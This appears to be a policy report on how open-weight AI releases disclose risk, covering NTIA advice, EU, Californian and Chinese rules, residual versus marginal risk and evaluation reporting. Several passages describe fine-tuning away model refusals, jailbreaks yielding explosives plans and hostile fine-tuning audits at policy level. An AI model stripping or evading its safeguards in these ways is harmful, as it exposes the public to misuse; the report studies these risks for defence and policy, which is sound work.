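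If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could ban a class of weights from public distribution, allow access only through hosted services, require a licence before release or make hosting platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. It could also intervene elsewhere without restricting the model, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

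An appendix shows how officials might decide what to do about a model that helps someone build a weapon. It uses a grid, with the education the person would need on one axis and the difficulty of buying the materials on the other. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. The other options in the grid are doing nothing and tightening security on fine-tuning APIs. The example is only an illustration, but it doesn't include warnings or documentation. NTIA treats disclosure as a way for the government to learn about risks and hardly considers it as a way to reduce them.

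NTIA also admits that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Much of its advice is about building that capacity.

### The wording on disclosure

The relevant recommendations are short. NTIA advises the government to:

- encourage standards and, "if appropriate", compel audits, disclosures and transparency for dual-use foundation models, whether open or closed
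- standardise testing and auditing methods as far as is reasonable
- encourage independent or government audits of certain closed-weight models, and require them where it has the authority
- set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, with the results public "to the extent possible"

The list is less strict than the word "compel" suggests. NTIA does not propose a disclosure rule or say when compulsion would be appropriate. Its specific comments on mandatory audits are about closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones. It wants them audited because they show what open models will be able to do later.

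That is a sensible way to get early warning of capabilities, but it reveals much less about safeguards. An audit of a closed model might show that it can help with a cyber attack, and officials could then expect open models to reach that level within months. The audit would not show whether a particular open model was trained on filtered data, or how quickly someone could fine-tune away its refusals. Those facts depend on its developer's choices, and only tests on that model can establish them.

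The item on testing before release applies most directly to open-weight developers, but NTIA does not specify who would run the tests, who would publish the results or what a published result should contain. Nor does it explain what might make publication impossible. Some limits would be reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, and NTIA worries elsewhere that compelled disclosures could be intrusive, expose proprietary information and burden small companies. But a developer could publish one sentence saying that its model had passed and argue that no more was possible.

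NTIA gave the transparency item little prominence when it released the report on 30 July. The accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) lists three activities under collecting evidence: government research, support for outside research and risk indicators. The list leaves out audits and transparency, which come first in the report.

The NTIA report describes model cards once, briefly, in a passage about how closed developers can also be more transparent. It calls them one method of describing a model's technical details, intended uses and performance in evaluations. It also mentions data sheets, which provide similar documentation for training data, but does not recommend that releasers publish either. The Partnership on AI's baseline practices for advanced open models are much more specific about disclosure.

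### Safeguard removal without a recommendation

The NTIA report recognizes that hostile users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards and freely distribute the result. It also warns that downstream developers can remove measures against discriminatory output in the same way.

According to an endnote, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. A releaser could publish this kind of figure about its own model, but in this case outsiders produced it after the release.

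Despite this knowledge, NTIA's recommendations do not include asking releasers to run a tampering evaluation, report what it would cost to undo their safeguards, warn users that refusals may not survive fine-tuning, or state the residual risk. Its closest recommendation is that the government prioritize research on technical and other ways of mitigating the risks of open models.

The report's purpose is a more likely explanation for this omission than the immaturity of the science. The President had asked for policy advice on whether and how the government should respond to open weights, so a list of good practices for developers was not the main product. NTIA does note that there was only limited understanding of how well different safeguards worked, and a required measurement with no agreed method could have produced numbers that nobody could compare. But even without an agreed method,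 a releaser could describe what it tried and what happened, or state that it tried nothing.

The report contains no instruction for developers to run tampering evaluations. A reader could infer one from the testing recommendation, since the order's definition covers models that someone could "easily" modify to become dangerous. A thorough official setting the criteria might well have made the same inference.

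### US policy since January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This left the NTIA recommendations, which had never been binding, without the policy they were written to serve. The revocation also ended a requirement, in a different section of the order, that developers of certain dual-use models report the results of their red-team tests to the government. NTIA had cited that requirement as a step towards better evidence.

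The new administration kept the report's support for openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models, left release decisions to developers, and assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt these models. It did not list risks that developers should disclose.

Federal policy became more interventionist in 2026, without doing much for people who download models. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. This resembles the pre-release testing NTIA had recommended, but it does not by itself give the public any results. How the framework treats developers that plan to offer a model for public download is also unclear. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was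 refusing to release details.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, applies to some companies that release open models. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published open weights. An auditor could in principle examine how such a company decides to release a model, but the steps reported so far concern internal controls, not the documents that accompany the weights. None of the six companies is Chinese.

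### Where the law requires disclosure

Outside federal policy, some disclosure is now compulsory. The main texts differ in whom they cover and in who gets to read the result.

| Text | Status | Whom it covers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Providers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open-source ones | Regulators, downstream developers and, for some items, the public |
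| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of complying with the Act | Companies that sign it | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Mainly the public |
| China's TC260 framework, version 3.0 | Guidance | Open-source providers, among others | Users |

The EU AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, including test results, and separate documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations to downstream developers. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use, are exempt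 from both kinds of documentation but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

The exemption is based on the idea that an open release is already transparent. This is partly true, because outsiders can examine the weights and run their own tests. But the weights do not record which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for or which weaknesses it found. The exemption removes the duty to explain limitations to downstream developers, who make many of the safety decisions after an open release.

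The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider that publishes the weights of such a model must still evaluate it, run adversarial tests and reduce any risks found. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the documentation goes to regulators, so a person downloading the model may never see it.

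The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet these obligations. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to make their safeguards robust against attacks, including fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This addresses the problem of open weights much more directly than anything NTIA recommended. Each signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks, and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out details that would weaken the signatory's safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

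Model adapters mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. An adapter can therefore publish a version with its safeguards removed without having to provide documentation under this part of the Act, though other laws may still apply to what people do with the model.

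California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication more directly. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, give the results and describe the role of any outside evaluators. It can put all this in a model card.

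SB 53 makes part of the model card compulsory for the largest developers. It does not separately require them to report how easily a user could undo the safeguards, and it lets them redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety. Its compute threshold also excludes smaller models, including the image generators behind much of the harm that NTIA documented.

In September 2026, China's TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which asks open-source providers to inform users of risks. This is a direct instruction to the releaser, which the NTIA report does not give, and the information is meant for the people who will run the model, unlike much of the EU documentation. But the framework is guidance, so a provider faces no penalty for leaving the warning out unless a separate law or contract requires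 it.

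## Stating the risk that remains after safeguards

A provider can meet a request to inform users of risks, such as the one in China's framework, with a single sentence that tells users almost nothing. To be useful, the sentence would have to describe the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the developer has applied every safeguard. Documents published with a model often substitute, for example, a general warning, a known limitation or a comparison with other models.

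### Four kinds of statement

The sentences in this table are invented, and so is the open-weight model they describe, M.

| Kind of statement | Invented example |
|---|---|
| General warning | "Like all language models, M may produce harmful content. Please use it responsibly." |
| Known limitation | "M often gets drug doses wrong when the question is in Swahili." |
| Marginal risk | "Volunteers wrote a convincing phishing email 3 percentage points more often with M than with the best earlier open model." |
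| Residual risk | "With all its safeguards on, M still wrote a usable phishing email in 12 of 100 attempts." |

The general warning applies to every language model, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The limitation is much more specific, and a hospital would want to know about it, but it describes where the model performs badly rather than what gets past the safeguards. If the developer added a filter to catch wrong doses, the errors it missed would be part of the residual risk.

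Residual risk is the amount of risk that remains after safeguards, while marginal risk is measured relative to some baseline. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if people can already download several others that are just as dangerous.

Even the last example gives only part of a risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a success rate in a test doesn't show how many people will try or how much money their victims will lose. Probability and severity are very hard to estimate for catastrophic harms. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that such events are rare and depend heavily on context, so comparisons are usually easier to make than absolute estimates. A developer may have to describe some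 residual risks in words.

Words can still be informative. Here is a vague statement about M, again invented: "We carried out extensive safety testing and consider the remaining risk acceptable." A more useful version might read:

> M can help with phishing. With its refusal training intact, it wrote a usable phishing email in 12 of 100 attempts. After one of our engineers spent two days fine-tuning it to comply, it wrote one in 83. We assumed an attacker working alone, with basic programming skills and $500. We did not test M with web access, which might make it more useful to a criminal. We released the weights because mail filters stop most of these emails, but we expect some additional fraud.

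The first test result is relevant to a company that runs M unmodified, and the second to anyone worried about deliberate misuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards because either can mislead by itself. Its review of disclosures from leading developers found that the developers rarely tested both versions.

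The description of the attacker matters because a result for an amateur is weak evidence of what a government laboratory could do. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave these assumptions unstated.

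The admission about web access is included because a test can reveal a danger but can't prove there is none. "We found no significant risks" may only mean that the testers had little time or poor access to the model.

Disclosing the remaining risk of phishing is unlikely to help attackers much, because phishing needs little expertise. Disclosure about biological weapons could help them more, so a developer could reasonably publish its conclusion and the kind of attacker it considered while keeping the details of the tests private.

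### What Partnership on AI asks developers to disclose

Partnership on AI comes close to requesting a statement of residual risk. The following clauses are from its list for specialised open models:

- Developers should disclose details such as "intended use cases, risks, limitations, and steps to mitigate harms". This is a baseline practice.
- They should disclose the methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps of any evaluations conducted before release. This is also a baseline practice.
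- They should give downstream developers documentation on intended uses, limitations, steps to mitigate risks and safe ways to build on the model. This is a recommended practice.
- They should provide "appropriate transparency into safeguards while protecting integrity". This is a recommended practice.

None of these clauses calls for an estimate of the risk that remains after mitigation. The developer of M could comply with the first clause by naming phishing as a risk and refusal training as the mitigation, without revealing that 12 attempts in 100 still succeeded.

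The second clause comes closer to covering the remaining risk. If the developer tested the finished model, an expert reader could learn a good deal about that risk from the results and the gaps in the testing. But a developer could also publish results from an earlier version. It could even publish benchmark scores unrelated to the risks it had named, because the wording doesn't link the list of results to the list of risks.

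Partnership on AI wants developers to estimate new risks by assessing their likelihood and potential impact. This is an internal practice, however, and Partnership on AI does not instruct developers to repeat the assessment after mitigation or to publish it. A careful developer might infer that it should do both.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Guidance that a developer of open-weight models helped to write now uses the term explicitly. In November 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Concordia AI published a framework for open-weight models close to the frontier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt an earlier set of rules, many of which assumed that the developer could restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. They judge risk on four dimensions:

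- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight. With downloaded weights, this could be almost anywhere.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Human attackers range from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without additional safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
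- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what the society can absorb. There is no formula for this comparison, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. Two honest developers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and an outsider could tell why only if the developers published their reasoning.

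The dimensions also interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users who lack the skill to do it themselves. A developer that plans only for amateurs can therefore underestimate what amateurs will eventually have access to.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
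| Green | Residual risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights in full |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted or approved users, or offers an API while assessing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats | Suspends or postpones release |

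The green zone is demanding because the developer has to accept the risk of modified versions of its model as well as the original. Under this framework, a company that immediately releases its weights to everyone is implicitly claiming that even an uncensored copy would be acceptable. It would be useful to have that claim in writing. The green zone requires model documentation, but its entry doesn't specify that the documentation should include the zone or the reasons for choosing it. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

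Models in the yellow zone need more caution, but a developer can still publish their weights at the end of a staged release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. If a model's weights are already public when it turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures elsewhere in society can still reduce the risk.

Tse and colleagues argue that the residual risk of an open-weight model depends largely on how durable its safeguards are. They describe safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, and say that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo it. Their claim that it is the only one is too narrow, because the effects of filtering the training data also stay in the weights, and they rank filtering among the most durable defences in their own chapter on mitigation. Because safeguards differ in durability, two models that refuse equally often at release can carry different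 residual risks.

They conclude from this that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open weights than for a model behind an API, and that developers should reflect this uncertainty in how they report and use the estimates. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be. The framework has no format for reporting the uncertainty. A simple option would be a range, which for M would run from 12 successes in 100 with the safeguards intact to at least 83 with them removed. Reporting only the 12 would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

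The framework addresses residual risk in model cards most explicitly in its discussion of internal reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. A card should disclose whether this reasoning is switched on, whether safety monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. This is sensible for a hosted service, but someone who downloads the weights may run no monitoring at all, so the developer would need to describe that case separately.

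Z.AI has an interest in rules that allow open release. Even so, the framework sets a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models than in closed ones, which makes open release harder. It is more lenient towards models well below the closed frontier, which need only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance, on the grounds that their marginal risk is low.

### The marginal risk argument

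The best-known version of this argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors include academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla. Their argument has five premises:

1. People already commit the harms in question, such as phishing, without open models.
2. Society already has defences against these harms. A spam filter can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.
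3. The risk of an open release is therefore the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow and existing defences fail to stop.
4. Defenders can adapt to new threats, sometimes with the help of the same models, which reduces the added harm.
5. Most studies of the dangers of open models have not measured this added harm.

Those studies therefore don't, by themselves, show that open models make society less safe. But Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and they don't claim that the added risk is zero.

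The first two premises are easy to accept for phishing but harder to accept for attacks that almost nobody can currently carry out. The fourth is a prediction that could be right for email and wrong for pandemics. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because it leaves open what the new model should be compared with.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for applying the argument. An analyst first describes the threat and the likely attackers, then the existing risk, and then the existing defences. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. A developer could use these steps as headings in a model card.

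The method doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific individual and then share that model with users who have no editing skills. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is no longer realistic.

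They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because in February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and attackers already had tools for this. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, and Zhang cites early polling of experts in which the balance seemed to favour attackers, at least in the short term. An assessment of marginal risk should carry a date because it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

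Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so it cannot determine whether a model should be released. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show where developers and online platforms need to cooperate, but has no way to enforce that cooperation.

### Five points or thirty

In a hypothetical test, volunteers attempt a harmful task. With a new open-weight model, 40% succeed, compared with 35% using the open models already available and 10% using web search alone.

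The new model adds 5 percentage points over the existing open models. This is roughly the increase the developer would prevent by keeping the weights private, since an attacker could still use the older models. The new model adds 30 points over web search, which is how much easier the task has become since people had only a search engine.

A developer can make an increase in risk look larger or smaller by switching between absolute and relative terms. A rise from 35% to 40% is 5 percentage points, or about 14%, while a rise from 10% to 40% is 30 points, or fourfold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. If a thousand people attempted the task, an increase of 5 points would mean 50 more successes,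 and 30 points would mean 300.

Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models and estimates the risk there from historical rates, incident reports and expert advice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds some value in comparing a new model with other available models, but warns developers not to justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous model.

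Closed models are another possible baseline, but only for the help an attacker can actually get from them. Kapoor and colleagues add that API safeguards can also fail, so a closed release is not necessarily safe.

Developers often don't say which baseline they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies, finds them inconsistent on this point, and recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes modern AI. In the illustration, a developer could easily publish both figures along with the 40%.

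### Five acceptable releases

The choice of baseline matters more over several releases. Suppose every developer considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 5 points to what the best available open model allows. The existing models in the illustration could then have reached 35% through a series of releases that each met this rule.

| Release | Success rate | Added to the previous best | Added to web search (10%) |
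|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | 25% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth | 30% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Fifth | 35% | 5 points | 25 points |

All five releases pass, and every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together the releases have raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, from 10% to 35%. The same rule would have blocked a single model that caused the whole increase. The new model, the sixth in the series, brings the rate to 40% and also passes.

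Each open-weight release can raise the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can't lower the baseline again.

The rule in the illustration is cruder than any real policy, but some companies compare themselves with their competitors. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this kind of marginal risk, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to conclude that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, stay more protective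 than the other developer and publicly acknowledge the change.

Some of these policies treat open models as part of the baseline. In its framework, Microsoft included "currently available open-weights models" among the tools it would compare a new model against. An open release can therefore affect the safeguards on closed models. If the releaser overstates what its model can do, or says too little about the model's safeguards, a competitor may wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

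Williams and colleagues give further reasons why following a competitor might raise the total risk. Accidental harm, such as from bad health advice, probably increases as more people use poorly protected models. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline lower its safety standards on the grounds that more passengers had died on a rival's flights.

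There is still a good argument for the narrower baseline, because the sixth developer did not cause the first 25 points and withholding its model would not remove them. But this shows only that the developer is not responsible for the whole increase. People deciding whether to strengthen hospital or computer defences need to know the total, which a report giving only the 5 points omits.

### Managing the risk downstream

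If no single developer can reduce the total harm, it may make more sense to stop it at a later stage. Kapoor and colleagues favour this approach for several kinds of misuse. Access to information may not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, in which case stronger measures could come later, such as when someone orders materials. Phishing emails could be stopped by mail filters. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open developers could not comply with rules making them responsible for downstream use, because they can do little to monitor or prevent it.

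Downstream defences have an advantage over safeguards in the model because they work against every model, including those people have already downloaded, and an attacker cannot disable them by fine-tuning. In the illustration, a check at the last step that stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would cut the success rate for the new model from 40% to 20%. Withholding the model would cut it only to 35%.

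But these defences have to exist and work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most such measures are against AI-related harms. They also explain that organisations tend to invest too little in them because the benefits are spread across society, while whoever builds the defence pays for it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves doubt that downstream measures will be enough for sexual images. Large platforms can remove the images, but people can still share them through smaller, anonymous or encrypted services.

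Resilience also varies between societies, which complicates the framework by Tse and colleagues. They write that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. Published weights reach all societies at once, including those with few defences. A developer that relies on strong defences in its own country should therefore say so.

The downstream approach also gives developers a reason to disclose more. A mail provider can't prepare for a new kind of phishing if nobody tells it what the model can do. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that open developers publish which safety practices they have carried out and which they are leaving to others. For M, the practices left to others might include an output filter, limits on automated email and a way to report abuse. A company building on M could then see which of these it still had to provide.

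## Reporting safety evaluations

The result given for the invented model M, 12 usable phishing emails in 100 attempts, depends heavily on how the developer ran the test. A tester who typed one plain request and accepted every refusal would get a lower figure than one who spent an hour rephrasing each request. If the developer publishes only the figure, readers can't tell which method the tester used.

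### What to publish besides the score

In a 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got to about step 11 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains most of what a reader needs to interpret that result.

| Element | What the institute disclosed |
|---|---|
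| Version | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, not run on the developer's own service |
| Method | A network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours; ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each |
| Effort to draw out capability | No special tuning for the model, so the result is probably slightly low |
| Baseline | Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, got about as far |
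| Tester | The institute itself |
| Limits | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Not tested | Anything other than cyber capabilities |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the token limit works roughly like a time limit.

The model version should be the easiest thing to report for an open-weight release, because others can download the file that the developer tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in model testing, favours such fixed versions and attack procedures that others can repeat. The developer still has to confirm that it tested the published file and not an earlier version.

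For misuse risks, Zhang distinguishes three evaluation methods: automated assessments, red teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. A model could do well in an automated biology quiz and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Describing the attacker before an evaluation would make it harder to choose one afterwards that the model happened to resist. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their analysis plans before a trial.

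Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's capabilities, including through better prompts, extra tools, fine-tuning and more attempts. The British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the same simulated network to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average but completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The average alone would have hidden the complete run, which matters because an attacker can always run the model again. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%.

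Some tests are inconclusive, which a table of passes and fails cannot show. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which acknowledged in February 2026 that even with extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Outside reviewers need to state the limits of their work too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports on fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss for harmful tasks. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the fine-tuning method and said that it had not judged the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights. Without that statement, readers could easily have taken METR's involvement as approval.

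EvalEval, which collects results from many sources for safety tests and other benchmarks, found that 78% of the results leave out at least one setting needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum output length or the settings that control how the model chooses its next word. The missing settings can matter. Scores diverged between variants of the setup in 475 (17%) of the 2,761 groups that EvalEval could compare.

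### Partnership on AI's clauses on testing

For advanced open models, Partnership on AI has separate guidelines on internal tests, external tests and red teaming. The following are all baseline practices:

- Internal tests should cover fairness, interpretability, harmful outputs and foreseeable unintended uses, with reviewers from fields such as ethics, security and social science. Developers should also test whether others could circumvent the safeguards after release.
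- Developers should give outside researchers controlled access to the model and consult independent auditors.
- Red teaming should continue throughout development and include independent experts, such as domain specialists and people whom the model affects.

The clause on publishing methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps is the same as the one for specialised open models. The word "gaps" is valuable because it means developers should disclose what they did not test. The clause doesn't mention the model version, the elicitation effort, the comparison baseline or who did the testing. Its list begins with "such as", so developers could add these four details, but they would still be following the guidance if they left them out.

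The guidance's wording on external tests is weaker for open models than for frontier models behind an API. The wording for open models, "controlled access", could mean only permission to send prompts, which would not let a researcher fine-tune the model. For frontier models with restricted release, the guidance specifies sufficient model access, computing resources and time. It also makes the independence of outside red teamers a baseline practice for these models, but only a recommended one for advanced open models. In one respect, open models need the stricter wording more, because a company can still correct a hosted model if its testers missed something.

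There are no separate guidelines on external tests or red teaming for specialised open models. The publication clause still applies to them, but it covers "any" evaluations conducted, so a developer that commissioned no outside tests has none to report, which seems acceptable for a music generator.

In its frontier and restricted cell, Partnership on AI also allows developers to withhold some findings. Developers should include what they learn from external tests in their public reporting "except for cases where sharing findings carries sufficient risk of harm". A similar exception applies to the list of key ingredients. The advanced and open cell has neither exception, so, read literally, it would have a developer publish the method and result of a test in which its model helped to design a pathogen.

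Partnership on AI probably did not intend this, since it also refers in the same cell to responsible disclosure and to weighing transparency against safety. An explicit exception would be clearer, particularly if it required the developer to say what the missing test covered and who had seen the result. Without that information, readers can't tell a withheld finding from a test that nobody ran.

### Full-access audits, shared tools and proportionality

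In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute named full-access audits and training-data filtering as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. An auditor with full access has the weights and can modify the model, which is comparable to an attacker's access, whereas an auditor with an API can usually only send inputs and read outputs. The term "full access" is therefore much more specific than "controlled access". The institute also called testing the worst a model can do after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases.

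Such an audit is mainly meant to inform the decision to release. Anyone with enough hardware can run a similar audit once the weights are public, but by then the decision has been made. The institute recommends detailed documentation as a separate technique and doesn't say that developers should publish the audit itself. It does provide an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of a release.

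The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety considered testing from the perspective of people who build products with open models. Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists for it in San Francisco in November 2024. The resulting report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. The same model may be safe enough for drafting marketing copy but dangerous in a hospital, where transcription tools have invented medical treatments that patients never received.

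François and colleagues want better tests for finished applications, including tests in more languages and tests of models that handle images and sound. They also say that disclosure could directly prevent the harm that occurs when people deploy a model after misunderstanding how it behaves. But testing the finished application does not protect against someone who downloads the weights to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues compared four earlier texts on managing open-weight risks and found that only the Columbia report did not cover tampering evaluations.

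Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and do not account for risk factors specific to open weights. They turned their proposals into a standard and reviewed 37 model families against it. Only one family met all of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

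Proportionality has a related meaning in European law, where a measure must suit its purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, applies this idea to testing. A suitable evaluation must provide information about a particular risk, given how people will access the model. A refusal test on the unmodified model would therefore be unsuitable for assessing the risk of hostile fine-tuning.

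The same text requires an evaluation to be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. CAISI's results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro show why. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro and three US models all scored between 93% and 96%, too close to tell the models apart. On PortBench, a private software engineering test, the same four models ranged from 41% to 78%.

These texts contain no open disagreement about small developers, but their proposals would distribute the costs differently. The UK AI Security Institute makes no allowance for a developer's size, although a full-access audit takes specialists and a good deal of computing power. François and colleagues worry more about companies building applications. Incompatible and duplicated safety tools raise these companies' costs, especially for those using open models, which lack the filters that usually come with a hosted service.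 They propose shared, open tools for all companies.

Partnership on AI's guidance varies the recommended work by the type of model and release, and does not reduce it for small companies. This is the better principle, because a company's size does not determine how dangerous its model is. However, a small company with a powerful model may be unable to afford the work. In that case, a public institute could run the audit, or the company could at least publish which tests it could not afford.

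### DeepSeek-R1 in January and September 2025

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its first widely used reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It issued a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, and a model card on Hugging Face. Together they explained in detail how the company had trained the model and listed many scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

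The report contained very little on safety. DeepSeek explained that a late stage of training rewarded the model for being harmless as well as helpful, based on the whole response, including the intermediate reasoning. It also reported that R1 scored lower than an earlier DeepSeek model on a set of factual questions in Chinese because the safety training made it refuse some of them, and that it would have scored above 70% without that training. DeepSeek listed limitations such as mixing languages and sensitivity to the wording of prompts. The model card added recommended settings and a permissive MIT licence.

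A downstream developer could learn from the documents that R1 had received some safety training and might refuse harmless questions. The documents included no rate of harmful answers, no results from jailbreak tests and no safety comparison with other models. A company choosing between R1 and another model for a public chatbot would have had to run its own tests or choose without this information.

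The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025 under the title *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. During review, DeepSeek added information about safety and its training data. In the article, DeepSeek acknowledges that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning can make such plans more workable. It also warns that further fine-tuning could damage the model's built-in protections.

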